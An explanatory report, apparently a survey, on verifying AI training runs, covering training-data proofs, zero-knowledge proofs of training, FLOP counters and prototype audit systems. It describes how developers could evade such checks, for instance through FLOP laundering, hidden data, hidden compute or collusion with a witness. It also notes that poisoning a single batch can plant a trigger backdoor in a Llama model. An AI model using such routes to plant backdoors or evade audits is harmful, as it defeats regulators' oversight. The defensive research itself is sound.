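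In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its training data during the run. A model that makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks per round would learn from 16 million transcripts over 1,000 rounds. Nobody can read the transcripts from round 500 in advance, because they depend on the weights that round 499 produced. An auditor could approve the tasks, the scoring program and the tools the model may use beforehand. The training system could also hash every transcript so that the auditor can examine a sample later.

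This leaves two weaknesses. If the approved tools include a web browser, each attempt can bring in text that no auditor has seen. The model may also acquire a dangerous skill from its own successful attempts, even if every task description looks harmless. An auditor who discovers such a skill afterwards can only ask the developer to return to an earlier copy of the weights.

### Checking a claimed training set as history

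All of this requires trusted devices to be in place during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a method that works without them. The developer gives the verifier a history of the run: the data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier then tests whether that history could be true.

One part of the method stops the developer from inventing a training history to fit a finished model. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a random number and hashes the result. A public program uses this last hash as a seed to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one word in one document would change both. A developer who trained on forbidden data would therefore struggle to find a permitted dataset that leads to the same model,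 though Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that this would be hard.

Another part relies on a quirk of training. A model fits the text it has just read slightly better than other text, and the effect then fades. The verifier measures it with the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts a text:

memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

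Suppose the average loss is 3.2 on documents the developer kept out of training. If the loss on a certain document was 3.3 before a segment of training and 3.0 after it, its memorisation, which is the average minus the document's own loss, rose from −0.1 to 0.2. A jump like this across many documents suggests that the developer trained the model on them in that segment. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped them.

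Finally, the verifier checks how far the weights moved between saved copies and retrains any segment that looks suspicious. If the retrained weights differ too much from the reported ones, the reported training history is probably false.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also found the memorisation effect in Pythia, a family of published models, and it was clearer in the larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training. They then simulated four kinds of cheating:

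- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the later model had no memory of the data from before it.
- **Inventing intermediate weights to hide such a jump.** The invented copies did not show the usual memorisation.
- **Skipping data.** The test could tell an honest segment from one that had left out as little as 5% of its data.
- **Adding secret data.** The memorisation test noticed nothing, because a verifier can test only documents it knows about. Retraining did reveal the additions, both when the extra data was half as much again of the same kind and when it was 5% of a different kind (computer code).

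The new tests take 1.3% of the original training compute. The verifier computes losses for four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text. Retraining takes more, adding another 5.6% for each of the 18 segments the verifier retrains. If a developer adds data throughout the run, retraining any segment should reveal it. If the additions are in one segment and too small to make the weights move noticeably further, a verifier who retrains two segments at random has only an 11% chance of choosing the right one.

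Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off). It also does not work for reinforcement learning, because generating the seed requires having the data in advance. It can, however, handle data that arrives in large instalments, with a new seed for each.

Later work has tried to catch smaller additions. In *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), an auditor checks individual training steps as they happen. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layer or layers, then compares them with the developer's. This takes about a third as long as the original step. In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the check reliably detected backdoors when 10% of a batch contained the trigger. Training on one such batch made a small Llama model refuse an average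 of 56% of requests containing the trigger, up from almost none.

These results are encouraging, but 10% of a batch is still a lot, and checking every step would take a lot of compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) concludes that statistical methods still have low detection rates for added data, that saving and replaying segments still takes substantial resources from both sides, and that existing methods suit only particular ways of training.

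Researchers can also look for traces of training data in the finished model. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that picks out, from a list of suspect documents, those the model probably trained on, while limiting the expected share of false identifications. This could expose a false claim that a model trained only on approved data, but only if the list includes unapproved documents that were used.

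### How thoroughly an auditor has to look

Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 1,000 of which contain forbidden material, and a person needs one minute to read each document. Suppose also that an automatic classifier recognises 90% of the forbidden documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The options would compare as follows, with 2,000 working hours in a year:

| Inspection | Forbidden documents found | Reading time |
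|---|---|---|
| People read everything | All 1,000, if nobody makes a mistake | 8,300 person-years |
| People read 4,000 random documents | Almost certainly none | 67 hours |
| A classifier checks a random 10%; people read what it flags | About 90 | 10 person-months |
| A classifier checks everything; people read what it flags | About 900 | 8.3 person-years |

Random sampling works well for checking a rule about proportions but badly for a rule that allows no forbidden documents. If 1% of the documents break the rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In the example, a sample of 4,000 has a 0.4% chance of including a forbidden document, and an auditor would have to read about 3 million documents to raise that to 95%. Running a classifier on a tenth of the data would alert the auditor to the problem, but removing the 90 forbidden documents it found would leave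 910.

Seddik and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning only a small part of the data, so even rare documents can matter. Enforcing rules against dangerous material therefore probably requires, at minimum, a classifier that checks every document, with people reading what it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

A classifier's mistakes are systematic, however. It may miss a whole category, such as text in a rare language or in code, and running it again will not help. A developer with a copy of the classifier could also reword documents until they pass. Petrie and Aarne fear developers would do much the same with workload scanners. The signed approval should therefore name the classifier and its version, so that a later auditor knows which data to recheck with a better classifier.

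The auditor also has to choose the sample after the developer commits to the root, using random numbers the developer could not predict. Each sampled document should come with its membership proof. Otherwise the developer could clean up the chosen documents or substitute others.

### Keeping the data private

Anyone who has a copy of a document can use its hash to check whether it is on the list, although the hash itself does not reveal the contents. Publishers could search for their books this way, which developers may not want. Short, predictable records are at greater risk because someone could guess their contents. If a form differs from a known template only in a nine-digit number, an ordinary computer could hash all billion possibilities in minutes.

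Developers can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it. They would reveal the number only for documents that someone needs to check. As Balan and colleagues explain, cryptographers call a commitment "hiding" if it reveals nothing about its contents and "binding" if nobody can later open it to show different contents. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding. The secret numbers would also stop publishers from searching the list on their own, so a regulator would have to decide whether developers' secrecy or publishers' ability to search comes first.

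The detailed record would still reveal roughly how large the dataset is and how often the run repeated each document. Guarantee processors could keep this information inside the cluster by checking the membership proofs themselves and issuing only a receipt, showing for example that every document in the run belonged to a certain root. Zero-knowledge proofs might do the same without trusted hardware, although *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for language models, proves facts about the finished model and does not cover the training data.

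Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to disclose its data, weights and code to the verifier. They suggest reducing this exposure by running the check on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would give the verifier only hashes in advance, and the full data would exist only on that cluster during the check.

An auditor could inspect a dataset in a similar way before training, by reading sampled documents on an isolated machine at the developer's premises and leaving with only their notes and the root. For a larger inspection, the auditor could send a classifier to run on the data in a trusted execution environment, which would attest to the program and release only the counts. The developer would want to read the program first to make sure it could not leak documents, but reading it would also show the developer how to evade the classifier.

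An auditor who takes no copies depends on the developer to keep the data. If a question arises a year later, the auditor can use the root to confirm that the developer has produced the same documents, but not to recover any that the developer has deleted. The storage required is too small to justify deleting them. At four bytes a token, the 15.6 trillion tokens behind the largest Llama 3 model take up about 62 TB, which fits on a few large hard drives. A regulator could make retention a condition of approval.

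## Cryptographic proofs that do not rely on a trusted AI chip

The methods described so far require the verifier either to trust a device in the developer's data centre or to see the developer's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both. It shows the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP while keeping the model secret. The AI chip would not have to be secure, because nobody can feasibly construct a valid proof of a false statement. This matters most between rival states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

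The obstacle to cryptographic proofs of training is the amount of computation and memory they need. The developer has to express the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, then prove that it knows values that satisfy them all. AI chips are fast because they multiply rounded 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proof systems use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits and have to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total, so the software has to work through the model one layer at a time.

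### Earlier proofs of training

In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about 1,000 parameters. In *zkDL* (2023), Sun and Zhang presented what they call the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved full training steps for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove, according to *zkLLMPoT*.

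Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models by proving less of the work. VeriLoRA covers low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a proof of Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run would take almost 150 years on the same hardware. Akgül and colleagues link each fine-tuning step to an approved dataset, so the proof fails if the developer swaps in an outside sample or skips an update.

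*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, checks only the finished model, not the training process. The developer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations take 41–59 seconds to prove, however long the training run was. But the proof does not show how much computation went into the weights.

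All of these systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one an AI chip normally performs. This difference matters for a claim about what the chips did during a particular run.

### What the developer publishes

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a different approach. The chips train the model in almost the usual way while the developer publishes hashes of the chips' work. The verifier later picks random parts of the run, and the developer has to prove that those parts are correct.

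Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash:

commitment = H( H(specification) ∥ root of the dataset ∥ root of the initial weights )

H is a hash function and ∥ joins its inputs. The specification describes one complete training step: the layers and their dimensions, the number formats, the order of additions, how the chips exchange data and how a random seed determines each batch.

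Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, because the public program that checks the proof contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use one public checking program for every model and have it read the specification as a secret input, so the verifier receives only the specification's hash. The verifier could still work out the model's number of layers and approximate size.

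During training, the developer hashes six blocks of intermediate results in every layer at every step. It publishes the hashes in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change all the later ones. An independent witness, such as a tap on the network cables, also hashes the traffic between servers. Without a witness, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

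The verifier chooses a random seed for the audit before training starts, but publishes only a commitment to it. After the developer finishes the chain and the verifier signs its last entry, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the parts to check. The developer therefore cannot confine its cheating to parts the audit will miss, and the commitment prevents the verifier from changing the seed.

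### Checking the chip's own arithmetic

When the verifier challenges a step, the developer loads the weights saved at that point and repeats the step on ordinary AI chips. It then gives the intermediate values to the checking program, which runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that proves that a program ran correctly without revealing the program's secret inputs. The checking program does not repeat the whole step. To check one number in the output of a layer, it:

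1. confirms that the relevant row of input values matches the published hash of the layer's input;
2. confirms that the relevant column of weights matches the published hash of the weights;
3. multiplies the row by the column, rounding as the chip does, and compares the result with the developer's value;
4. confirms that this value matches the published hash of the layer's output;
5. if the chip sent the value to another server, confirms that it appears in the message the network witness hashed.

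Rounding makes matrix multiplication difficult to prove, because the result depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

For exact numbers, a verifier can check a claimed matrix product C = A × B by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. With rounded numbers, the two results can differ even when C is correct, because their terms are added in different orders.

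Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore write the chip's rounding rules as equations, with an estimated 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. One of the matrix multiplications in the largest Llama 3 model produces about 33.5 million numbers from 2,048 tokens, and each number takes 16,384 multiplications and additions. Checking all of these numbers would take about 5 × 10^13 equations, compared with about 7 × 10^9 for checking 4,605 of them.

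### The genesis proof and the sampled steps

The genesis proof connects the opening commitment to actual computation. After the developer publishes the commitment, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one full training step on the documents at those positions, starting from the committed weights. It then proves that the documents belong to the committed dataset and that the step followed the specification. The resulting weights become the first link in the chain.

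Later proofs cover whatever parts the audit selects, from one matrix multiplication to a full training step. They also show that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old weights and the update. Software can combine many proofs into one file of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

To answer a challenge about a training step, the developer needs the weights from that step. Each copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 GB, so storing one for each of the 975,000 steps in the run described earlier would require about 790,000 TB. The cost estimates assume that the developer keeps only the latest 100 copies, or 81 TB. The verifier would then have to audit the run in short windows, and the paper's security analysis does not yet cover this version. Alternatively, the developer could save occasional copies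 and recreate the steps between them exactly.

### Advance claims and the running counter

A developer can add claims about the run to the opening commitment, such as a maximum number of FLOP, a maximum number of steps or the absence of reinforcement learning. For a compute limit, every step proof includes a public counter:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

F(t) is the total after step t, F_step(t) is the compute that the specification implies for that step, and F_max is the committed maximum. If the total exceeds the maximum, the developer cannot produce a valid proof. The chips would still run, so the scheme exposes a violation but does not prevent it.

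A 405-billion-parameter model takes 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP per step, as calculated earlier, so a maximum of 10^25 FLOP would let the developer prove about 257,000 steps. The FLOP count comes from the declared dimensions, so it would leave out padding and other extra work that a hardware counter would include.

The counter is less powerful than the formula suggests, because the present protocol proves only a sample of the steps. For a dense model with a fixed batch size, every step uses the same amount of compute, so anyone who knows that amount can multiply it by the number of steps to get the total. The verifier needs evidence that the specification is true, which the sampled proofs provide, and that the number of steps is right, which the network witness provides.

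Claims about data also depend on sampling. A developer might commit to a public classifier and claim that it would flag less than 1% of the dataset. The verifier picks random positions, and the developer proves that the documents there belong to the dataset and how the classifier rated them, without revealing the text. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the risk of an unrepresentative sample:

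chance that the sample understates the true share by e or more ≤ exp(−2ne²)

where n is the number of documents checked. With 60,000 documents and e = 0.5 percentage points, the limit is 5%. If the classifier flags no more than 0.5% of the sample, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would flag less than 1% of the dataset. Like the auditor's random samples described earlier, the method suits a rule about proportions but not a rule that allows no forbidden documents.

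### What a random sample misses

If a share f of the numbers in a block are wrong and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is

(1 − f)^k

For f = 1% and k = 4,605, this is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. The same sample is much weaker against rarer errors:

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10^−20 |
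| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 95% |
| A single number out of 33.5 million | 99.99% |

Sampling works well against a developer who uses different weights or a different batch, because that would change almost every number in a block, but it works badly against someone who needs to change only a few. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the 1% level as a choice rather than a threshold. Ten times as many checks would give the same protection at 0.1%, but would take about ten times as much work. They do not establish how small a change could still be useful to an attacker.

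Some parts of the model get less protection. Attention, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computation to check because the chip never stores some of the intermediate values. The compute estimate therefore includes only 500 checks of each attention output, which would miss a 1% deviation about 0.7% of the time.

The verifier also has to choose which steps to check. If 1% of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.0043% chance of missing them all. If only one step out of 975,000 is false, the sample has about a 0.1% chance of including it. One false step can do harm. In the experiments by Seddik and colleagues described earlier, training on a single poisoned batch planted a backdoor in a small Llama model. The scheme is therefore much better suited to enforcing compute limits than to proving that only approved data was used, since exceeding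 a compute limit by a useful amount takes many steps.

### What it would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% |
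| Storing 100 copies of the weights | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% |
| Genesis proof on a small batch | About $1,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Later proofs | About $326,000 | 0.33% |
| Total | $2–10 million | 2–10% |

Making training repeatable adds the most overhead. The developer has to reproduce its earlier results bit for bit, but many processes on a chip add numbers in whatever order they finish, so results can vary between runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much enforcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips. The slowdown was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. The estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model uses the same range.

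A run of that size would probably slow down more. Developers of very large models usually split individual matrix multiplications between the chips in a server, and the chips then have to add up their partial results. The test did not include this. For transfers above 128 MB, the only settings the team found that gave repeatable results cut the speed of this exchange by 64–89%. The team proposes to write its own software for the exchange and expects that to remove most of the loss.

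The estimate for the later proofs covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of one pass through a layer, 100 of six layers in a row and only 10 of full steps. A full-step proof would take about 7 hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Full proofs of 1,000 steps, the sample size behind the figure of 4.3 × 10^−5, would cost about $14 million and bring the total to between 16% and 24% of the budget.

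Even the $14,000 may be too low, because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Each number in a weight update is a sum of contributions from all the tokens in the batch. By the paper's formula, a full-step proof for a batch of 16 million tokens would take more than 200 times as much work. The verifier could check a random part of the batch instead, but would then miss more deviations.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that older methods would have an overhead of about 5 × 10^5 times the cost of training, or $50 trillion for a $100 million run. The newer method would cost less mostly because it checks less. At $14,000 each, proofs of all 975,000 steps would cost about $14 billion, or 140 times the training budget, even if they checked only a sample of the numbers in each step.

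### Hiding compute from the counter

The security analysis considers a developer who uses more compute than it declares. Each way of doing so should leave a different trace:

| Method | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| Wider layers than declared | The committed weights have the wrong shape for the specification |
| More layers than declared | Results at the last declared layer do not match the rest of the calculation; traffic between servers increases |
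| More data than declared | Some batches contain documents from outside the committed dataset |
| More steps than declared | The network witness counts more exchanges than the chain has steps |

If a developer trains on a times as much data as it declared, the chance of detecting this with Q random checks of the batches is

1 − a^(−Q)

If a developer used ten times the declared data, two checks are enough to detect it with 99% confidence. Seven checks are enough if the developer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used 10% more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full set of checks for a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

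The protocol depends heavily on the network witness. The developer computes the published hashes, so it could invent hashes for a smaller model and produce valid proofs for that model while training a larger one. The invented hashes would be consistent with each other, so only the traffic between servers would reveal the larger model. A model small enough to train on one server may produce no such traffic. In the basic version of the protocol, the witness also uses a secret key that the developer may know but the verifier does not. The analysis assumes that the developer and the witness do not collude.

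### Whether the initial weights are fresh

All four traces come from work done during the observed run. A developer could first train a model in secret and commit the result as its "initial" weights, and the counter would still start at zero. The genesis proof would be valid, because it shows only that the first observed step started from the committed weights. Petrie and Aarne try to prevent this FLOP laundering with an auditor's statement or a delay, but the new protocol requires neither.

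Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave it to a later upgrade. Using the upgrade first requires an exact specification of how a developer generates and stores random initial weights, including the number formats and probability distributions.

A verifier could check that a model's starting weights had not already been trained by using Choi and colleagues' method, in which a public program generates those weights from a seed. The verifier would recompute a random sample of the weights. If the weights had been trained before, almost all of them would differ from the program's output, so checking a few hundred should be enough. If the developer wanted to start from an existing model, the compute count could begin at that model's proven total.

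A less reliable test would be to have the genesis proof reveal the model's loss. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size assumed in the cost estimate, should have a loss of about ln(128,256), or 11.8. A trained model's loss would normally be much lower. But a developer could replace the last layer of a trained model with random numbers, which would raise the loss while preserving most of what the model had learned.

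The counter also leaves out any compute that another model spent writing documents in the dataset, some of which counts under the EU's rules.

### Open problems and newer results

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, and does not yet work for mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. The witness also cannot observe traffic between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They argue that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years. But the cryptographic route may not be faster than modified network cards, because Petrie and Aarne's more optimistic timetable for those cards ends in spring 2029.

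The riskiest open problem is proving backpropagation. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in a chip's native floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million parameters. Kaizen handled a larger model, but in whole-number arithmetic. A fundamental obstacle would require redesigning the protocol.

Hardware faults are another difficulty. Chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. These could cause an honest developer to fail a check, and a developer who made a deliberate change could blame it on a fault.

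*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extends earlier work on proofs for rounded numbers from approximate sums to layered computations with many additions and multiplications. It also gives a zero-knowledge version. Allowing small errors is risky because a cheating prover could use the full allowance at every stage to hide a large error. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output leaves a detectable error at each earlier stage, except with small probability.

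Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this kind of shortcut could reduce the computation their proofs require by a factor of 10 to 100. But the new proofs show that a result is close to the exact answer, whereas the June proposal checks that the chip followed its own rounding rules. Someone would still have to show that a developer could not exploit the tolerance over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Das and colleagues' work is theoretical, and the precision it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the computation.

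Proofs of inference (running a trained model) have become much faster. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. An earlier system, zkLLM, took about 0.4 seconds a token for a 13-billion-parameter model on an older chip. Xia and colleagues warn against direct comparisons because the systems differ in security levels and number formats. They also report that an industrial prover uses 8-bit integers, which can be added without rounding errors. Training entirely in such integers would make the fast matrix check possible again, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model trained that way.

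One of the three, in a 2026 Manifund funding request titled *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, thinks the work would most likely fail because secure protocols are too expensive and affordable ones are open to attack. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is similarly cautious. It still prefers repeating the computation on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

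## Experiments with working prototypes

Most of the designs have not been built, but several teams have made smaller systems that sign or check records of real training jobs. These systems usually address a commercial problem, such as a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants evidence that the company did the work. None of them reports a total in FLOP, but they show the overhead of producing a signed record and how likely a verifier is to catch a false one.

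### A bill of materials signed by a training platform

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. Its platform trains a model on the developer's behalf and writes the list itself. The list includes hashes of the dataset, the starting model and the finished model, along with the training settings and the software environment. The platform signs every list with the same private key.

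A developer who could run their own code on the platform could falsify the list. The platform therefore accepts only data, a model and settings, and runs a fixed training program on them. So far it supports classification and regression in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. The team tested it on a computer with one Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming chip. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes, so it added 3% to the shorter run and under 0.2% to the longer one.

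Anyone with the public key can check the signature, then hash the dataset or model and compare the result with the list. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that this check reliably detects later changes to the files. It does not detect poisoned data in a valid format, because the platform doesn't evaluate the data's content. The record's accuracy depends on the platform operator's honesty and the security of its servers. The team suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service. A frontier developer would still have to hand over its model and data and give up its own training code.

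Each list covers one training job, and the platform cannot yet link it to an earlier model's list. If a developer uploads a starting model trained elsewhere, the list identifies that model only by its hash.

### A graph of signed steps

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype closest to a compute graph, built for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting update to a coordinator, which averages the updates and returns a new shared model. Any participant could cheat, for example by skipping a filter that removes personal information.

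Each task in the system runs in its own isolated environment on a processor. When the task finishes, the environment produces a signed record with hashes of the inputs, the code and the output. A round with four participants has ten tasks: four of local training, four that add random noise to protect privacy, one that averages the updates and one that produces the new model.

The auditor's software checks the signatures, then links two records wherever the output hash of one matches an input hash of the other. Different kinds of cheating should leave different marks on the graph:

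- If someone altered an update on its way to the coordinator, the hashes do not match and a link is missing.
- If a participant skipped the noise, all the links are there but the graph has the wrong shape.
- If a participant changed the code, its hash is not on the auditor's approved list.
- If a participant changed its dataset between rounds, the dataset's Merkle root changes.

The graph can also show that training used the output of an approved filter, without revealing any data to the auditor. Guo and colleagues tested this with a classifier that removes abusive text. This added 2% to the training time. The auditor would still need to judge whether the filter worked well.

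The largest test trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, split between four servers with one H100 each. The system slowed this run by less than 10% and every other model tested by less than 12%. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data took about 0.7 seconds. For a simulated job with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary server verified the signatures and built the graph from 162 MB of records in 19 seconds.

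The graph stays small because one record covers a whole round of a participant's training, while Petrie and Aarne's design would log individual operations. An auditor therefore has to trust the isolated environment for everything that happens within a round. The experiments measured speed and storage, but they did not test whether an auditor would catch each kind of cheating. That claim rests on reasoning about the design. The design also needs a change to AMD's firmware that outsiders cannot make, so the team used a virtual security chip for signing instead, which gives slightly weaker protection.

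### Why two honest runs disagree

A verifier who does not trust the chip has to repeat some of its work. The verifier cannot rely on repeating a training step and comparing hashes of the weights, because the weights from two correct runs usually differ in their last digits. This happens because a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions, as the earlier example of 100,000,000 + 1 showed.

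Different chips split long sums differently, and different software may merge operations or round at different points. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences carry over and the hashes do not match.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was an early attempt to check training by repetition. The developer keeps a log of intermediate weights, the data used for each step, hashes of that data and the training settings. A verifier repeats selected steps and accepts small differences. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test as

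d(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

where θ_i is the set of weights before the step, x_i the data, g the training step, θ_{i+1} the developer's reported result, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance. Later researchers judged this insufficient because a tolerance wide enough for honest differences can also admit dishonest ones.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) needs no tolerance because it makes the replay exact. The developer and verifier calculate at a higher precision than they need, then round the output of each layer. Rounding removes most small differences between chips, but values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently. If one chip gets 0.12499 and another gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way.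 The weights then match exactly, so the two sides can compare Merkle roots.

The rounding log can become very large because it has to cover the whole model, even if the developer is training only a small part of it. The zero-knowledge proposal described earlier also requires exact repetition, but would achieve this by fixing the order of the additions. The newer prototypes allow small differences and are designed to limit what a cheater can hide in them.

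### Recomputing a block of layers and steps

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. The provider trains on ordinary chips and saves intermediate results. It gives the customer hashes of those results and can also sign the hashes. Later, the customer picks parts of the run for a trusted execution environment to recompute.

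A trusted execution environment usually has too little memory for a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on 2,048 samples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps. If each block covers 4 layers and 8 steps, the run has 128 blocks. The provider saves only the results passed between layers at block boundaries and the weights at the start and end of each group of steps.

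To check a block, the trusted execution environment:

1. loads the saved data and confirms that they match the hashes;
2. repeats the calculations inside the block;
3. compares its results with the provider's, allowing for small numerical differences.

The output of each block has to match the input of the next. The chain of blocks begins with the customer's data and a base-model hash that the provider published before the contract. The customer can therefore check that the fine-tuning started from that base model, but learns nothing about how the provider trained it.

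The largest model tested was Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters. Hashing and saving the data added 11–28% to its training time, depending on the block size, and the saved data took up 179–304 GB for 2,048 samples. These figures are for a simple optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights). With AdamW, a more common optimiser that stores extra numbers for each weight, the overhead for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 21% to 33%.

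Checking takes much longer than recording. With the largest blocks, one check of the 14-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes. The run has 80 such blocks, so checking four of them (5%) one after another takes eight minutes, while the original training took less than two minutes. The checks can run in parallel and do not occupy the provider's AI chips.

The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the provider has to falsify. Jin and colleagues calculate these chances for the 8-billion-parameter model:

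| Cheating | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Poisoning 10% of the data | 10% of the blocks that read the data | 98% |
| Changing 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

The second and third rows show that it helps to know which part of the computation to check. Data enter at the first layers, so a customer worried about poisoning can check only those. The same approach would suit a regulator that wants to confirm that training used an approved dataset.

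The team also tested whether a provider could hide an attack within the tolerance. During training, the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor were orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest runs. When the model was only answering questions, honest runs in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, differed enough to hide a manipulation. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers.

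### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A single distance between two sets of weights can hide a large change to a few of them. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients rather than weights. A gradient lists how strongly and in which direction a batch of data would push each trainable weight. Training programs often limit or scale down the gradient before updating the weights, which can make a deviation harder to see in the weights.

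The customer first measures how much honest runs differ. The team did this with ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They repeated the same training on each, recorded the differences in the gradients, and set separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile and other percentiles up to the largest difference. They tripled these limits for use against attackers.

During training, the provider saves the model's weights at regular intervals. Afterwards, it posts Merkle roots of these weights and of the finished model on a blockchain, a public ledger that it cannot edit. A random draw then selects some of the intervals. Each member of a committee starts from the weights saved at the beginning of a selected interval, repeats the training to its end, and computes the gradient for one batch of data twice, once with its own final weights and once with the provider's.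 If the differences between the two gradients exceed any of the limits, the member rejects the interval.

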